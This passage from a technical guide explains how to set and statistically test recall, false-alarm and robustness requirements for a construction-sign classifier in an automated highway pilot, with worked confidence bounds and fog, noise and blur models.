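Checks made while driving also affect how strict each target must be. Burton calls the share of a given kind of error that such a check catches its diagnostic coverage. If a check removes 90% of phantom signs, the classifier can produce ten times as many for the same final rate. Missed signs are harder to catch because there is no output to examine. Radar cannot read a pictogram, and a map may not include roadworks that began that morning, so the highway pilot depends heavily on the classifier to avoid misses. Burton suggests that minimising false negatives and tolerating some sporadic false positives may be better than treating both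 errors alike.

### Four properties for construction signs

The same method can be applied to the requirement "Do not miss construction signs" by asking why the network might mislabel one.

The classifier may have seen too few examples. Herd and Burton's training data contained 1,500 images of construction signs, but at 30 images per track, these show only about 50 physical signs. A network can learn those 50 well and still lack generalisation, the property it needs to recognise a sign with a different background or mounting.

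The classifier may also recognize a sign in clear images but fail when fog, dirt or sensor noise alters the image, which makes robustness a second property to test. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, find that robustness still has no agreed formal definition, so a requirement has to state which alterations it covers and how large they may be.

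A network that does well on average may still do badly on a group of signs. If all ten of Herd and Burton's false negatives came from one physical sign, recall would be 67% on that sign and 100% on the other fifteen. Low recall on a single sign could be due to chance or a local problem such as glare. If the network does systematically worse on a whole group, such as all signs photographed at dusk, it is biased.

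The fourth and final property is reliable confidence, meaning a low calibration error. If the network labels a construction sign correctly in every frame, but always with a confidence below the handover threshold, the pilot stays on.

| Property | Claim | Metric | Test data | Harm if the property fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The classifier recognises construction signs it has not seen before | Recall | New physical signs, in the proportions found in the operational design domain | The pilot stays on at roadworks that differ from the training examples |
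| Robustness | Noise, fog or occlusion within stated limits costs little recall | Recall at each level of alteration | The same images with and without the alteration | One cause, such as fog, spoils every frame of an approach |
| Absence of bias | No sign type, place or condition has much lower recall than the others | Lowest recall in any group, and the gap between groups | Enough physical signs in each group | Drivers on certain routes or at certain times bear most of the risk |
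| Reliable confidence | Stated confidence matches the share of correct labels | Calibration error | New images, with the confidence of each label | The pilot ignores correct labels or acts on wrong ones |

Three of the four metrics are forms of recall, so the choice of test images largely determines which property a test measures. A photograph of a new sign in fog tests generalisation and robustness at once. If the network misses the sign, developers cannot tell whether the new sign or the fog caused the error. Adding artificial fog to an image that the network had classified correctly isolates the fog's effect, provided the artificial fog is realistic.

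Even the effect of recall on safety depends on the driving situation. Shahbeigi and Hawkins note that missing a speed-limit sign is less dangerous on an empty highway than on a busy one. The harm in the last column should therefore influence how strict each target is.

These four properties also may not be enough. Burton traces some phantom pedestrians to spurious correlations in the training data, and a sign classifier could similarly learn to recognise construction signs partly by the red-and-white barriers behind them. If every construction image in the test data also shows barriers, the classifier could pass all four tests and still miss a sign that stands alone, hundreds of metres before the roadworks.

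Burton and Herd treat whether the list is complete as a separate source of uncertainty. They recommend analysing the failures found in testing and adding a property when the existing ones do not explain them. They also keep a direct test of the original requirement, to check that meeting the chosen properties satisfies it. For the highway pilot, this test could involve driving the whole system past real roadworks and counting the handovers.

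### Other ways to divide the requirement

The AMLAS method requires at least two kinds of requirement, one for performance and one for robustness. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to stop signs. Its robustness requirement uses the same metric and threshold as its performance requirement. To meet it, the component must reach the threshold across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, so good results in clear weather cannot make up for failures in fog.

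Hawkins uses the same list and asks for data on every viable combination of these features. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each and the other features have three each, which makes 1,728 combinations. Some of these cannot occur, but the 480 construction images in the German test set would cover less than a third of the 1,728 even if each showed a different combination.

AMLAS handles balance between sign types through data requirements, and Hawkins asks for an equal number of samples of each sign. Balanced data helps but does not ensure equal performance, because some signs, such as the triangular danger signs, are harder to tell apart. Developers still need to measure recall for each sign type.

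Shahbeigi and colleagues instead divide the operating domain into "partial operational domains", each covering a specific kind of scenario, and develop performance requirements for one at a time. With a separate requirement for low sun, the pilot in the invented example would fail at 60%, despite its weighted average of 98.3%. This approach is stricter than Burton's formula, but each part needs its own evidence. If developers divided the 16 construction signs in the German test set evenly among ten parts, each part would have only one or two. A part that is too broad can also hide a weakness, just as the whole domain can.

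ISO/PAS 8800 includes a set of AI safety properties from which developers can derive requirements. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, who work at the chip company Qualcomm, apply three of them to a module that decides whether a car is inside its operational design domain:

- **Robustness:** accuracy falls by less than 1% under position errors of up to 5 metres, blurred or noisy images, and light to moderate rain or fog.
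- **Reliability:** the module is right at least 99% of the time by day and night, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.
- **Bias and fairness:** accuracy differs by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between wet and dry roads.

These thresholds are illustrative, and the two reliability limits are far apart. The module produces at least five results a second, or 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 wrong results in that time, whereas the other limit allows one. The two limits are compatible only if the stricter one always applies, or if a "false classification" means a whole episode of wrong results.

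The list of nine requirements omits reliable confidence, although two of the nine depend on it. The car must request a safe state when the module's confidence falls below 0.80, and slow down when confidence stays below 0.75. If the module reports a confidence of 0.95 when it is wrong, neither safeguard will activate. This is a good reason to treat calibration as a separate property.

### One number for three requirements

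For performance, Hawkins reduces the three stop-sign requirements (on missed signs, false detections and position) to one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

To calculate average precision, developers accept the reported stop signs one at a time, from most to least confident. They calculate precision and recall after each one, then plot precision against recall. Average precision is the area under the curve. The "mean" in mean average precision usually refers to an average over object classes, but here there is only one. With 43 sign types, a component that never found a stop sign could still score 0.98. A report counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

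A component can meet this target and still fail the requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of frames. Suppose a test contains 1,000 frames with a stop sign, and the component finds the sign in 920 of them and gives every correct report a higher confidence than any false one. Precision stays at 1 until recall reaches its maximum of 0.92, so average precision is 0.92. The component passes, although it missed 80 signs and the requirement allows only 50. Since average precision calculated in this way cannot exceed recall, the target would have to be at least 0.95 to rule this out.

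Even an average precision of 0.98 would not guarantee enough recall in use, because average precision covers all confidence thresholds and the car uses only one. Suppose another component finds the sign in 980 of 1,000 frames and again ranks every correct report above any false one, but 180 of the correct reports have a confidence below the car's threshold. Its average precision is 0.98, yet the car registers the sign in only 80% of frames. Average precision depends on the order of the confidences, not their values, so it doesn't measure how many correct reports fall below the threshold.

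The result also depends on how many frames without stop signs the test includes. Paterson and colleagues word the requirement on false detections more clearly than Hawkins, as a probability of less than 1% in each frame. Consider a component that finds 95% of stop signs and reports a false one in 0.9% of empty frames, which satisfies both requirements. Assume that its false reports are spread evenly through the confidence ranking:

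| Frames with a stop sign | Frames without one | Correct reports | False reports | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 9 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 950 | 900 | 0.49 |

The same component passes one test and fails the other. Most frames on a real drive contain no stop sign, so the lower score may be closer to what developers would measure on the road.

The position requirement is in metres, but intersection over union measures overlap in the image. Hawkins does not specify a minimum overlap, but 0.5 is a common choice. For a sign 0.75 metres wide, a box of the right size reaches that limit when it is 0.25 metres too far to one side, well within the permitted 1.2 metres. Errors in distance can be much larger. If the car judges distance from the size of the box, a box centred on the sign but 29% too small in width and height still has an overlap of 0.5. The car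 would then place a sign 80 metres away at 113 metres.

Hawkins recognises that developers who use a composite metric must understand how it reflects the separate measures. Developers must also justify that the threshold satisfies all three safety requirements, which includes calculating distances from the video images. The worked example does not justify 0.90 in this way. Paterson and colleagues go further, saying that a single value is rarely enough to define a performance threshold for safety, but they use the same 0.90 in their own example. Burton also considers area-under-the-curve measures of limited use here, because false negatives and false positives have different consequences.

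Mean average precision is still useful for comparing many candidate models before anyone has chosen a confidence threshold. Hawkins uses it to screen candidates, then weighs missed signs against false detections when selecting the final model. For acceptance, it would be safer to set separate targets for recall, false detections and position, and to test them at the threshold the car will use.

Shahbeigi and colleagues set separate targets for recall, precision and position in their lane-marking study, but the position target contains a mistake. They require a mean squared error below 0.66 metres, to match the permitted sideways error of 0.66 metres. But squared errors are in square metres, and a mean of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres. The limit should be 0.44 square metres, which is the square of 0.66 metres.

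## Setting and testing the recall target

A recall target for the highway pilot might read: "The classifier SHALL recognise at least 99% of construction signs, at 95% confidence, with at most one needless handover per 1,000 km." The limit on handovers rules out a classifier that labels every sign "construction", and the confidence level means that a test on a single sign is not enough.

### One target for each dangerous sign type

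The target names a single sign type because overall accuracy hardly changes when the classifier fails on one type. About a third of the GTSRB images show speed-limit signs, so high overall accuracy depends heavily on classifying those signs well. Giving every error the same weight lets the most common signs affect the score most, although Stallkamp and colleagues chose this weighting on the grounds that every sign is equally important, however often it appears.

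Overall accuracy can also favour a model that does worse on rare sign types. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, MobileNetV3, a small network for devices with little computing power, had an overall accuracy of 92.65%, compared with 92.60% for the larger ResNet50. On sign types with fewer than 40 test images each, MobileNetV3 scored 80.9% and ResNet50 scored 83.8%. Averaging recall over sign types gives rare types as much weight as common ones, but good results on one type can still hide bad results on another. ResNet50's average recall over 454 types was 86.3%. That could mean that it does moderately well on every type, or that it misclassifies every image of about 60 types and no images of the rest.

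### Confusions of unequal danger

Recall also treats all wrong labels alike, although some do more harm than others. A cost matrix corrects for this by assigning a cost to every pair of true and reported signs. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, drew one up for GTSRB with three levels. Harmless confusions, such as a pedestrian crossing read as a school crossing, cost 0. Minor ones cost 1, and those that could cause a serious accident, such as a limit of 30 read as 80, cost 10. A classifier's score then follows from its test results:

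risk = sum over all wrong pairs of (share of test images with that confusion × its cost)

safety score = 1 / (1 + risk)

Gao and colleagues used the score to compare ways of combining three networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0) that each classify the same image. In soft voting, the system adds up the networks' confidences and picks the label with the highest total. They set the weights on one half of the GTSRB test set and compared the results on the other half, which has 6,315 images:

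| System | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 | 27 | 96.98% |
| Soft voting, equal weights | 98.32% | 14 | 47 | 97.12% |
| Soft voting, weights based on risk | 98.40% | 11 | 24 | 97.92% |
| Soft voting, weights chosen by GPT-4o | 98.50% | 13 | 42 | 97.35% |

The most accurate system was the vote with weights chosen by GPT-4o, a language model. It made about six fewer errors than the vote with weights based on risk, but more of its errors were harmful. However, the difference in severe errors was only two, and it disappeared when Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on a new random split, where both systems made 14. The test images also have no record of which physical sign they show, so both halves probably contained frames of the same signs, and the weights may suit those signs better than new ones.

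The ranking also depends on the penalty for severe errors. Gao and colleagues also tried a simpler vote, in which each network's label counts according to its weight. It made 16 severe and 27 minor errors. With 10 points per severe error and 1 per minor error, its total is 187, the same as soft voting with equal weights. (Their published score for the simpler vote is lower than these counts imply.) The simpler vote would rank as safer if a severe error counted for 5 points, and soft voting would if it counted for 20.

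The individual entries in the matrix need as much care as the factor of ten. The matrix treats mistaking a stop sign for a general danger sign as harmless, but a car that makes this mistake may drive straight through a junction. Each entry has to reflect what the driving function in question does with the label. For the highway pilot, any label other than "construction" leaves the system on, so all wrong labels for a construction sign are about equally harmful and plain recall is the right measure.

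### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the pilot's confidence threshold raises recall at the price of more false alarms. If the two kinds of error have known costs, these determine the threshold. Suppose a missed sign costs ten times as much as a needless handover. With p as the probability that the sign really is a construction sign, handing over is the cheaper choice whenever

10 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

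This holds for any p above 1/11, or about 0.09. So an image with a confidence of 0.80 for "general danger" and 0.15 for "construction" would trigger a handover, if a confidence of 0.15 means a 15% chance.

It may be easier to agree on how many needless handovers drivers will accept than on a ratio of costs. Suppose the limit is one per 1,000 km and the car passes 2,000 other signs over that distance. The classifier may then raise a false alarm at one sign in 2,000. With invented test results, the choice might look like this:

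| Threshold | Recall | Needless handovers per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 96.0% | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 98.0% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 99.4% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 10 |

The lowest of these thresholds that stays within the limit is 0.5, which gives a recall of 99.0%. If the recall target from the hazard analysis were 99.5%, none of these thresholds would meet both the target and the limit. Developers would then need a better classifier or a second source of information, such as a map.

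The false-alarm limit should be a rate per kilometre or per hour, because precision depends on how common construction signs are. Herd and Burton's network raised 10 false alarms on about 12,150 images of other signs. At the same rate per sign on the road, it would cause 1.6 needless handovers per 1,000 km, slightly above the limit in this illustration. Its precision was 98% on GTSRB, where one image in 26 shows a construction sign. If only one sign in 1,000 on the road were a construction sign, nearly half of all handovers would be needless.

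Developers need to choose the threshold using validation data, not the test set. If they try several thresholds on the test images and keep the best, they have partly fitted the classifier to those images, and the measured recall will probably be too high.

### What 470 out of 480 can prove

Herd and Burton's network recognised 470 of 480 construction images, a recall of 0.979. Its true recall, over all the construction signs it could ever meet, may be lower. Suppose for now that the 480 images are independent and representative. If the true recall is r, the probability of exactly k misses in n images follows the binomial formula:

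P(k misses) = C(n, k) × (1 − r)ᵏ × rⁿ⁻ᵏ

One can find how low the true recall could be by trying different values of r. If r were 0.95, a test of 480 images would produce ten or fewer misses less than 0.1% of the time. If r were 0.97, it would do so about 15% of the time, so 0.97 is still quite compatible with the result. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound at 95% confidence is the value of r at which this probability is exactly 5%, here about 0.965.

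A Bayesian calculation gives almost the same number. If the prior, the belief about recall before the test, is that every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, then after 470 hits and 10 misses the recall follows a Beta(471, 11) distribution. Its mean is 0.977, and 95% of its probability lies above 0.965. This distribution also gives the probability of meeting any target. The chance that the true recall is at least 0.98, the rounded figure that Herd and Burton report, is only about 37%.

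Herd and Burton also use this distribution, and give a 95% interval from 0.956 to 0.991. Recalculating the 95% interval gives 0.962 to 0.989, and their figures match a 99% interval. They recommend assuming the lower end of the interval instead of the measured 98%, so the error makes their estimate more cautious. They then discount the result further for other weaknesses in the evidence.

In Hawkins's stop-sign example, a detector that finds 97% of signs, followed by a classifier with 97.9% recall, just reaches the required 95% of frames. But the bound from a test like this one supports a recall of only 96.5%, which brings the whole component down to 93.6%.

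The calculation is simplest when the classifier makes no mistakes. A classifier with recall r gets all n signs right with probability rⁿ, so developers need n large enough to push rⁿ below 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(r)

For high targets, this is roughly 3 divided by the tolerable miss rate. Allowing one miss makes the test more than half as long again:

| Recall to show, at 95% confidence | Independent signs needed with no misses | With one miss |
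|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.995 | 598 | 947 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The shortest test, which requires the classifier to get 299 signs in a row right, is also the hardest to pass. A classifier with a true recall of 0.995 exceeds a target of 0.99 but has only a 22% chance of passing this test. It would have about a 75% chance of passing a test with 1,700 signs and up to ten misses allowed. Developers who expect their classifier to be only slightly better than the target should therefore plan a large test.

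Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) give a much stricter example in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. Their target is a miss rate of at most 0.002 on images with a stop sign, at 99.99% confidence. A classifier with exactly that miss rate would miss about 200 of 100,000 test images. To pass at the required confidence, a classifier must miss fewer than 149.

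Labelling errors tighten the limit further. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, that every wrong label in the test set hides a miss:

true miss rate ≤ miss rate measured on the test set + share of wrong labels

If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, those errors use up half of the tolerable miss rate, and the classifier must miss fewer than 64 images to pass. If the tolerable miss rate were 0.001 or less, the same share of wrong labels would make the test impossible to pass. At miss rates this low, checking the labels may help more than adding images.

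### Counting signs instead of images

The 480 construction images show only 16 physical signs, so they are not independent. If the classifier either recognises a sign in all of its frames or misses it in all of them, the test has only 16 independent results. Even a perfect score would then show, with 95% confidence, only that recall is at least 0.05^(1/16), or about 0.83.

The truth is probably less extreme, because frames of one sign do differ. Stallkamp and colleagues picked 30 evenly spaced frames from each longer recording for exactly this reason. A distant sign is small and coarse, a near one may be blurred by motion, and the light can change in between. Statisticians describe the dependence with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if frames of the same sign fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. With m frames per sign, n images are worth about

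n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 30 frames per sign, a correlation of just 0.1 reduces 480 images to the equivalent of 123, and the lower bound for Herd and Burton's network falls from 0.965 to about 0.94. A correlation of 0.3 leaves the equivalent of 49.

Developers can avoid guessing ρ by counting each sign once, according to whether the full decision rule registered it in time or missed it. The binomial formulas then apply to the number of signs. To show with 95% confidence that the rule misses at most 0.005 of signs, developers need to test 598 signs without a miss.

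If developers want a bound on recall per frame, they can use a cluster bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole signs. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) uses it for a similar problem, in which AI reviewers look for errors planted in scientific papers and several errors share one paper. For the construction signs, the procedure would be:

1. Draw 16 signs at random from the 16 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some signs appear several times and others not at all.
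2. Calculate recall over all the frames of the signs drawn.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times.
4. Take the value that 95% of the results reach or exceed as the lower bound.

The bound depends on how the ten misses are spread across signs. If ten different signs each have one missed frame, it is about 0.973. If all ten misses belong to one sign, it is about 0.938, because that sign sometimes appears three times among the 16.

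Sixteen signs are too few to trust this method, and it fails when the classifier makes no mistakes. Every resample then has a recall of 1, so the lower bound is also 1, whereas the exact calculation for 16 signs gives 0.83. To fix this, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding an invented cluster to the data before resampling. It also tests a more conservative version of the bootstrap that resamples both the clusters and the items within them.

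The public GTSRB test set doesn't show which frames belong to the same track, because Stallkamp and colleagues shuffled the images and removed that information to stop contestants from exploiting it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, faced a similar gap. It had 670 generated answers to 52 prompts but only the overall rate of a behaviour, so it calculated the interval as if there were 52 observations. For a recall of 0.979 on 16 signs, the same approximate formula (the Wilson interval) gives a lower bound of 0.82. With only 480 construction images, developers could also regroup the frames by eye in an afternoon, which would give a more reliable bound.

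No analysis can make up for the small number of signs. GTSRB has about 66 construction signs. Even if developers could use all of them as unseen test signs and the classifier missed none, they could demonstrate a recall of only 0.956. But the benchmark comes from just ten hours of driving. At that rate, a car would pass 299 new construction signs in about 45 hours and 2,995 in about 450. Both are practical for a car manufacturer, although a single miss would lengthen the test.

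Different signs can also share a cause of failure. Two signs at the same roadworks stand in the same light and rain, and the car passes them within seconds of each other. The unit to count or resample is then the roadworks or the whole drive. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) provides confidence intervals for performance metrics on clustered data and a way to estimate from a small pilot study how large the full test must be. In its real-data example, accounting for the clusters materially changed the conclusions.

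Kläs and colleagues list correlation within the data among the threats to their result but do not calculate its effect. If the 100,000 images in their strict stop-sign test came in tracks of 30, they would show about 3,300 signs. In the worst case, where all frames of a sign fail together, a test with no misses would show only that the miss rate is at most 0.0028 at 99.99% confidence, which is above the target of 0.002. Meeting the target would take about 4,600 signs, or 138,000 images, with no misses.

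### Keeping the test independent of training

All of these bounds assume that the test signs are new to the classifier. If frames of one physical sign appear in both the training and the test data, the network can recognise that sign's scratches and background, and the test gives little evidence of how it performs on other signs. Stallkamp and colleagues therefore kept all frames from each track of a sign in the same set. They note that it is unclear whether the training and test signs overlap in two earlier studies, which reported accuracies of 92.4% and 95.5%.

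The problem persists. Zhao and colleagues keep each original photograph and its artificially altered copies on the same side of their main split, but this rule does not keep different frames of one sign together. Their data include GTSRB, which has tracks of 30 frames. Unless each track happened to stay on one side of the split, many test images have near-copies in the training set, and the accuracies on the main split are probably somewhat too high. Their tests on held-out countries avoid the problem by leaving out the whole source dataset.

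Repeated testing on the same images causes a slower kind of leakage. If 20 classifiers all had a true recall of 0.979 and made their mistakes independently, they would average ten misses each on the same 480 images, but the luckiest would typically miss about five and so appear to have a recall of 0.99. Real classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult images, which makes the effect smaller. The effect may still have contributed to the top score of 99.71% on the public GTSRB leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik.

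Repeated testing after failures raises the chance that an inadequate classifier will pass. At 95% confidence, a classifier just below the target has a 5% chance of passing. If ten successive versions are all just below the target and each gets a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Reusing the same test set adds another problem, because developers who study the failures will tune the classifier to those particular images. A sound procedure is to keep the final test set sealed, use it once, record every attempt and collect new signs after a failure.

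The test signs must also be representative. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang et al., 2022) distinguishes tests that estimate how often a classifier fails in actual operation from tests that search for as many failures as possible. Searching is useful for improving a classifier, but its results shouldn't be used in the binomial formula. If engineers pick 300 of the dirtiest construction signs they can find, they will measure recall on dirty signs rather than on the mix of signs the classifier will encounter on the road.

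### Signs from elsewhere

Signs with the same meaning can look different from one country or region to another. *TSCLIP* (2024), which combines data from ten countries or regions, shows this even for common types such as "stop" and "no overtaking". A classifier trained on one country's signs may therefore have lower recall in another country.

Zhao and colleagues repeated their test on unseen German signs for other countries, each time leaving that country's images out of the training data. ResNet50 scored 95.1% on Belgian signs and 84.6% on Polish ones. Differences in image quality and sign types between the datasets may explain part of the gap. But CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and text before it was trained on signs, scored 97.2% on the same Polish images, so most of them must be readable. These accuracies cover all sign types, so a manufacturer who wants to sell the highway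 pilot in Poland would still have to measure recall on Polish construction signs.

Computer-generated signs could supply the required number of test images, but the resulting bound on recall would apply only to signs produced by the same program. Sielemann and colleagues generated 500 images of each sign type, each with its own pattern of wear. If the images are independent, a classifier that recognised all 500 construction signs would have a lower bound of 0.994 on its recall for such generated signs. The images work well for training, since a network trained only on them scored 98.3% on the real signs in GTSRB. Sielemann and colleagues caution that test data must meet considerably higher demands, because using synthetic signs for testing would require showing how errors on them relate to errors on real ones.

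The stop-sign calculation by Kläs and colleagues also allows for images from outside the classifier's intended scope, for instance because the car has crossed into France or Germany has changed the design of its signs. They assume that 0.05% of images are of this kind and count them all as misses, because nobody can test everything that might lie outside the scope. This lowers the allowed miss rate within Germany from 0.002 to 0.0015. A GPS check that catches about half of the out-of-scope images would raise it to about 0.00175.

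## Robustness to noise and occlusion

A robustness target sets a minimum recall for each disturbance at each level of severity, so that good results in clear weather cannot hide failures in rarer conditions such as fog. Developers take the disturbances and their ranges from the operational design domain and define each disturbance by a physical quantity. They then check simulated images against real ones, set the minimum recall, and increase the severity of the disturbance until the classifier fails.

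### From words to physical quantities

In the British Standards Institution's example, Hawkins requires the stop-sign component to keep its mean average precision of 0.90 over six features of the operating domain. Most of the ranges are words, and two engineers could easily disagree about what "medium" fog is. The last column suggests quantities that would settle it:

| Feature | Range in the example | Possible physical quantity |
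|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | Rainfall in millimetres per hour |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | Visibility in metres |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 | Degrees between the sun and the camera's line of sight |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | Light falling on the sign, in lux |
| Obscuration | none, 10%, 50% | Covered area, its position and its texture |
| Damage | none, minor, severe | Remaining contrast, or the angle of a bent sign |

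The list has no entry for blur, and Hawkins leaves sensor noise to the pre-processing step. A checklist such as CV-HAZOP, which lists ways the light, the air, the object or the camera can mislead computer vision, helps to find such gaps. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used it in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* and judged 954 of its 1,470 entries relevant to changes in a single image.

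Fog shows what a physical definition adds. Light from the sign fades exponentially with distance, and light scattered by the droplets takes its place. If x is the value of a pixel between 0 and 1, and C is the colour of the fog, the camera records

x′ = t × x + (1 − t) × C, with t = exp(−β × d)

Here d is the distance to the sign and β is the density of the fog. Meteorologists usually report the visibility V instead, which is the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast remains, so β is about 3 / V. A requirement can therefore replace "medium fog" with "a visibility of 200 metres", which a roadside instrument can measure.

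Numbered severity levels are less informative than they look because they can be unevenly spaced. *RESBev* (2026), a study of cameras for automated driving, defines three levels for each disturbance. It darkens an image by multiplying the brightness by 0.85, 0.325 or 0.3, so levels 2 and 3 are almost the same but level 1 is much milder. If a classifier passes level 1 and fails level 2, its limit could be anywhere between 0.85 and 0.325.

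Developers also need to know whether the simulated images resemble real ones. Hawkins's data contained too few images of heavy rain, so the example adds synthetic ones, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. A generative model might alter the sign while adding the weather, for instance by smudging a pictogram. Hawkins has people inspect a random sample, which should catch gross errors like this.

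Developers need a paired test to check whether simulated weather is as hard for the classifier as real weather, because inspection can't show this. They photograph the same signs on a clear day and in fog of measured visibility, add simulated fog of the same visibility to the clear photographs, and compare recall in real and simulated fog. If recall is 97% in simulated fog and 93% in real fog, the simulation is too easy, and results from it aren't enough on their own to show that the classifier meets its target. The difference is likely to be largest for severe disturbances. *From Snow to Rain* (2026), a study of sign classifiers under snow and rain, notes that training with handcrafted effects helps on average but often fails under severe corruption, because such effects cannot reproduce details like the texture of snow.

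### Noise, blur and compression

Light reaches a pixel as separate photons, so the number that the pixel counts varies at random. If it collects N photons on average, and the electronics add noise with a standard deviation of r, then

signal-to-noise ratio = N / √(N + r²)

With r = 5, a pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a ratio of 100. At dusk, when it collects only 100, the ratio is 9. Many robustness tests use a simpler formula:

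x′ = x + σ × z

where z is a random number that the program draws for each pixel from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. *RESBev* sets σ to 10%, 20% or 30% of the difference between the brightest and darkest values in the image. This keeps the noise in a fixed proportion to the contrast, whereas in a real camera the proportion grows as the light fades. To represent dusk, a test has to darken the image and raise the relative noise together.

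Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

x′(i, j) = Σ α(k, l) × x(i + k, j + l), with weights α that add up to one

*DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) imitates poor focus, or grease and water on the lens, by averaging nearby pixels with weights from a bell curve. A wider curve means more blur. For motion blur, the weights are equal along a line whose length is the distance the image moves during the exposure. Suppose a car travelling at 50 mph passes a sign 5 metres to the side, and its camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels and an exposure of 20 milliseconds. During the exposure, the sign's image moves 0.7 pixels at a distance of 80 metres and 11 pixels at 20 metres. Forward motion therefore mostly blurs signs that the car has almost reached, when it is too late to brake comfortably. At longer distances, poor focus and vibration matter more.

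Compression matters if the camera sends compressed video, or if the test recordings were stored that way. The JPEG format divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength c of each pattern to a multiple of a step q:

c′ = q × round(c / q)

Rounding removes any pattern weaker than half a step. With the same camera, a sign 0.75 metres wide is only 19 pixels across at 80 metres. One block spans two-fifths of that width, so coarse rounding can erase the pictogram.

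### Severity curves and the haze result

Once the levels have physical definitions, developers can measure recall at each one. An average over the levels hides what they need to know, as these invented results for two classifiers show:

| Fog | Recall of classifier A | Recall of classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 93.0% |
| Light | 99.0% | 92.5% |
| Medium | 98.0% | 91.5% |
| Dense | 71.5% | 91.0% |
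| Average | 92.0% | 92.0% |

If the target is 98%, classifier A meets it up to medium fog, so the highway pilot could use A in those conditions and return control to the driver before the fog becomes dense. Classifier B misses the target even in clear weather. The average across fog levels hides both A's failure in dense fog and the range in which A is usable. Setting a minimum for each fog level shows both, but each level then needs enough physical signs to support its own confidence bound.

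*DeepCert* models haze with the fog formula, replacing 1 − t with a severity ε, so that 0 leaves the image unchanged and 1 turns it into a single flat colour. For each image, it uses a binary search to find the severity at which the classifier's label changes. The program tests the middle of the range, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Nine halvings locate the change to within 0.002. The accuracy at a given severity is the share of images whose labels change only above it, and plotting this accuracy against severity gives a severity curve.

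The search assumes that once a classifier fails, it keeps failing as the haze thickens. If the classifier misreads an image at a haze level of 0.3 but gets it right at 0.5, the search returns a breaking point above 0.5. A few extra tests at lower levels would catch most such cases.

In *DeepCert*, Paterson and colleagues plotted these curves for six networks they had trained to distinguish seven German speed limits. The network that was most accurate on clear images (98.8%) fell behind another (98.4%) once the haze exceeded about 0.7. The second network also did better when the contrast changed. Among the four simpler networks, the one most accurate on clear images lost its lead after only a little haze. The classifier with the best recall in clear weather may therefore not be the best one for fog.

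Recall for one speed-limit sign stayed high even at a haze severity of 1, where every image is a blank rectangle, because both of the best networks gave blank rectangles that label. The limit on false alarms therefore also has to apply at each severity.

Hawkins uses the *DeepCert* method to test the stop-sign component in fog, which is particularly hard for the sensor in the example. The selected model's mean average precision stays at 0.90 or above up to a haze of 0.5. In the journal version of the example, Paterson and colleagues call the curve behind this result illustrative and say the result supports the robustness requirement only if 0.5 exceeds the haze levels expected in normal operation. The curve may not come from a stop-sign detector, since Hawkins calls the selected model "Model 3b", which is also the name of one of the speed-limit classifiers in *DeepCert*.

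Whether 0.5 is enough depends on the distance to the sign, which the haze number leaves out. The fog formula supplies the connection:

| Visibility | Haze on a sign 80 metres away | Distance at which haze reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.21 | 231 m |
| 350 m | 0.50 | 81 m |
| 200 m | 0.70 | 46 m |
| 100 m | 0.91 | 23 m |
| 50 m | 0.99 | 12 m |

A component that works up to a haze of 0.5 can thus read stop signs at the required 80 metres only if visibility is about 350 metres or more. This conversion is approximate, because stored pixel values are not proportional to light and a clear photograph already contains a little haze. With a visibility of 100 metres, the component reads the sign reliably only within 23 metres, but a car braking comfortably from 30 mph needs 26 metres to stop. With a visibility of 200 metres, the distance increases to 46 metres, enough to stop from about 40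 mph if the component needed no time to confirm the sign. The result would support a rule that ties maximum speed to measured visibility, but not a general claim that the component is robust to fog.

### Sampled tests and worst-case search

A recall of 98% in noise can mean two things, depending on the test. In a sampled test, developers add random noise to each image and count how often the classifier is right. In a worst-case search, they try many noisy versions of each image and count the image as a success only if the classifier gets every version right.

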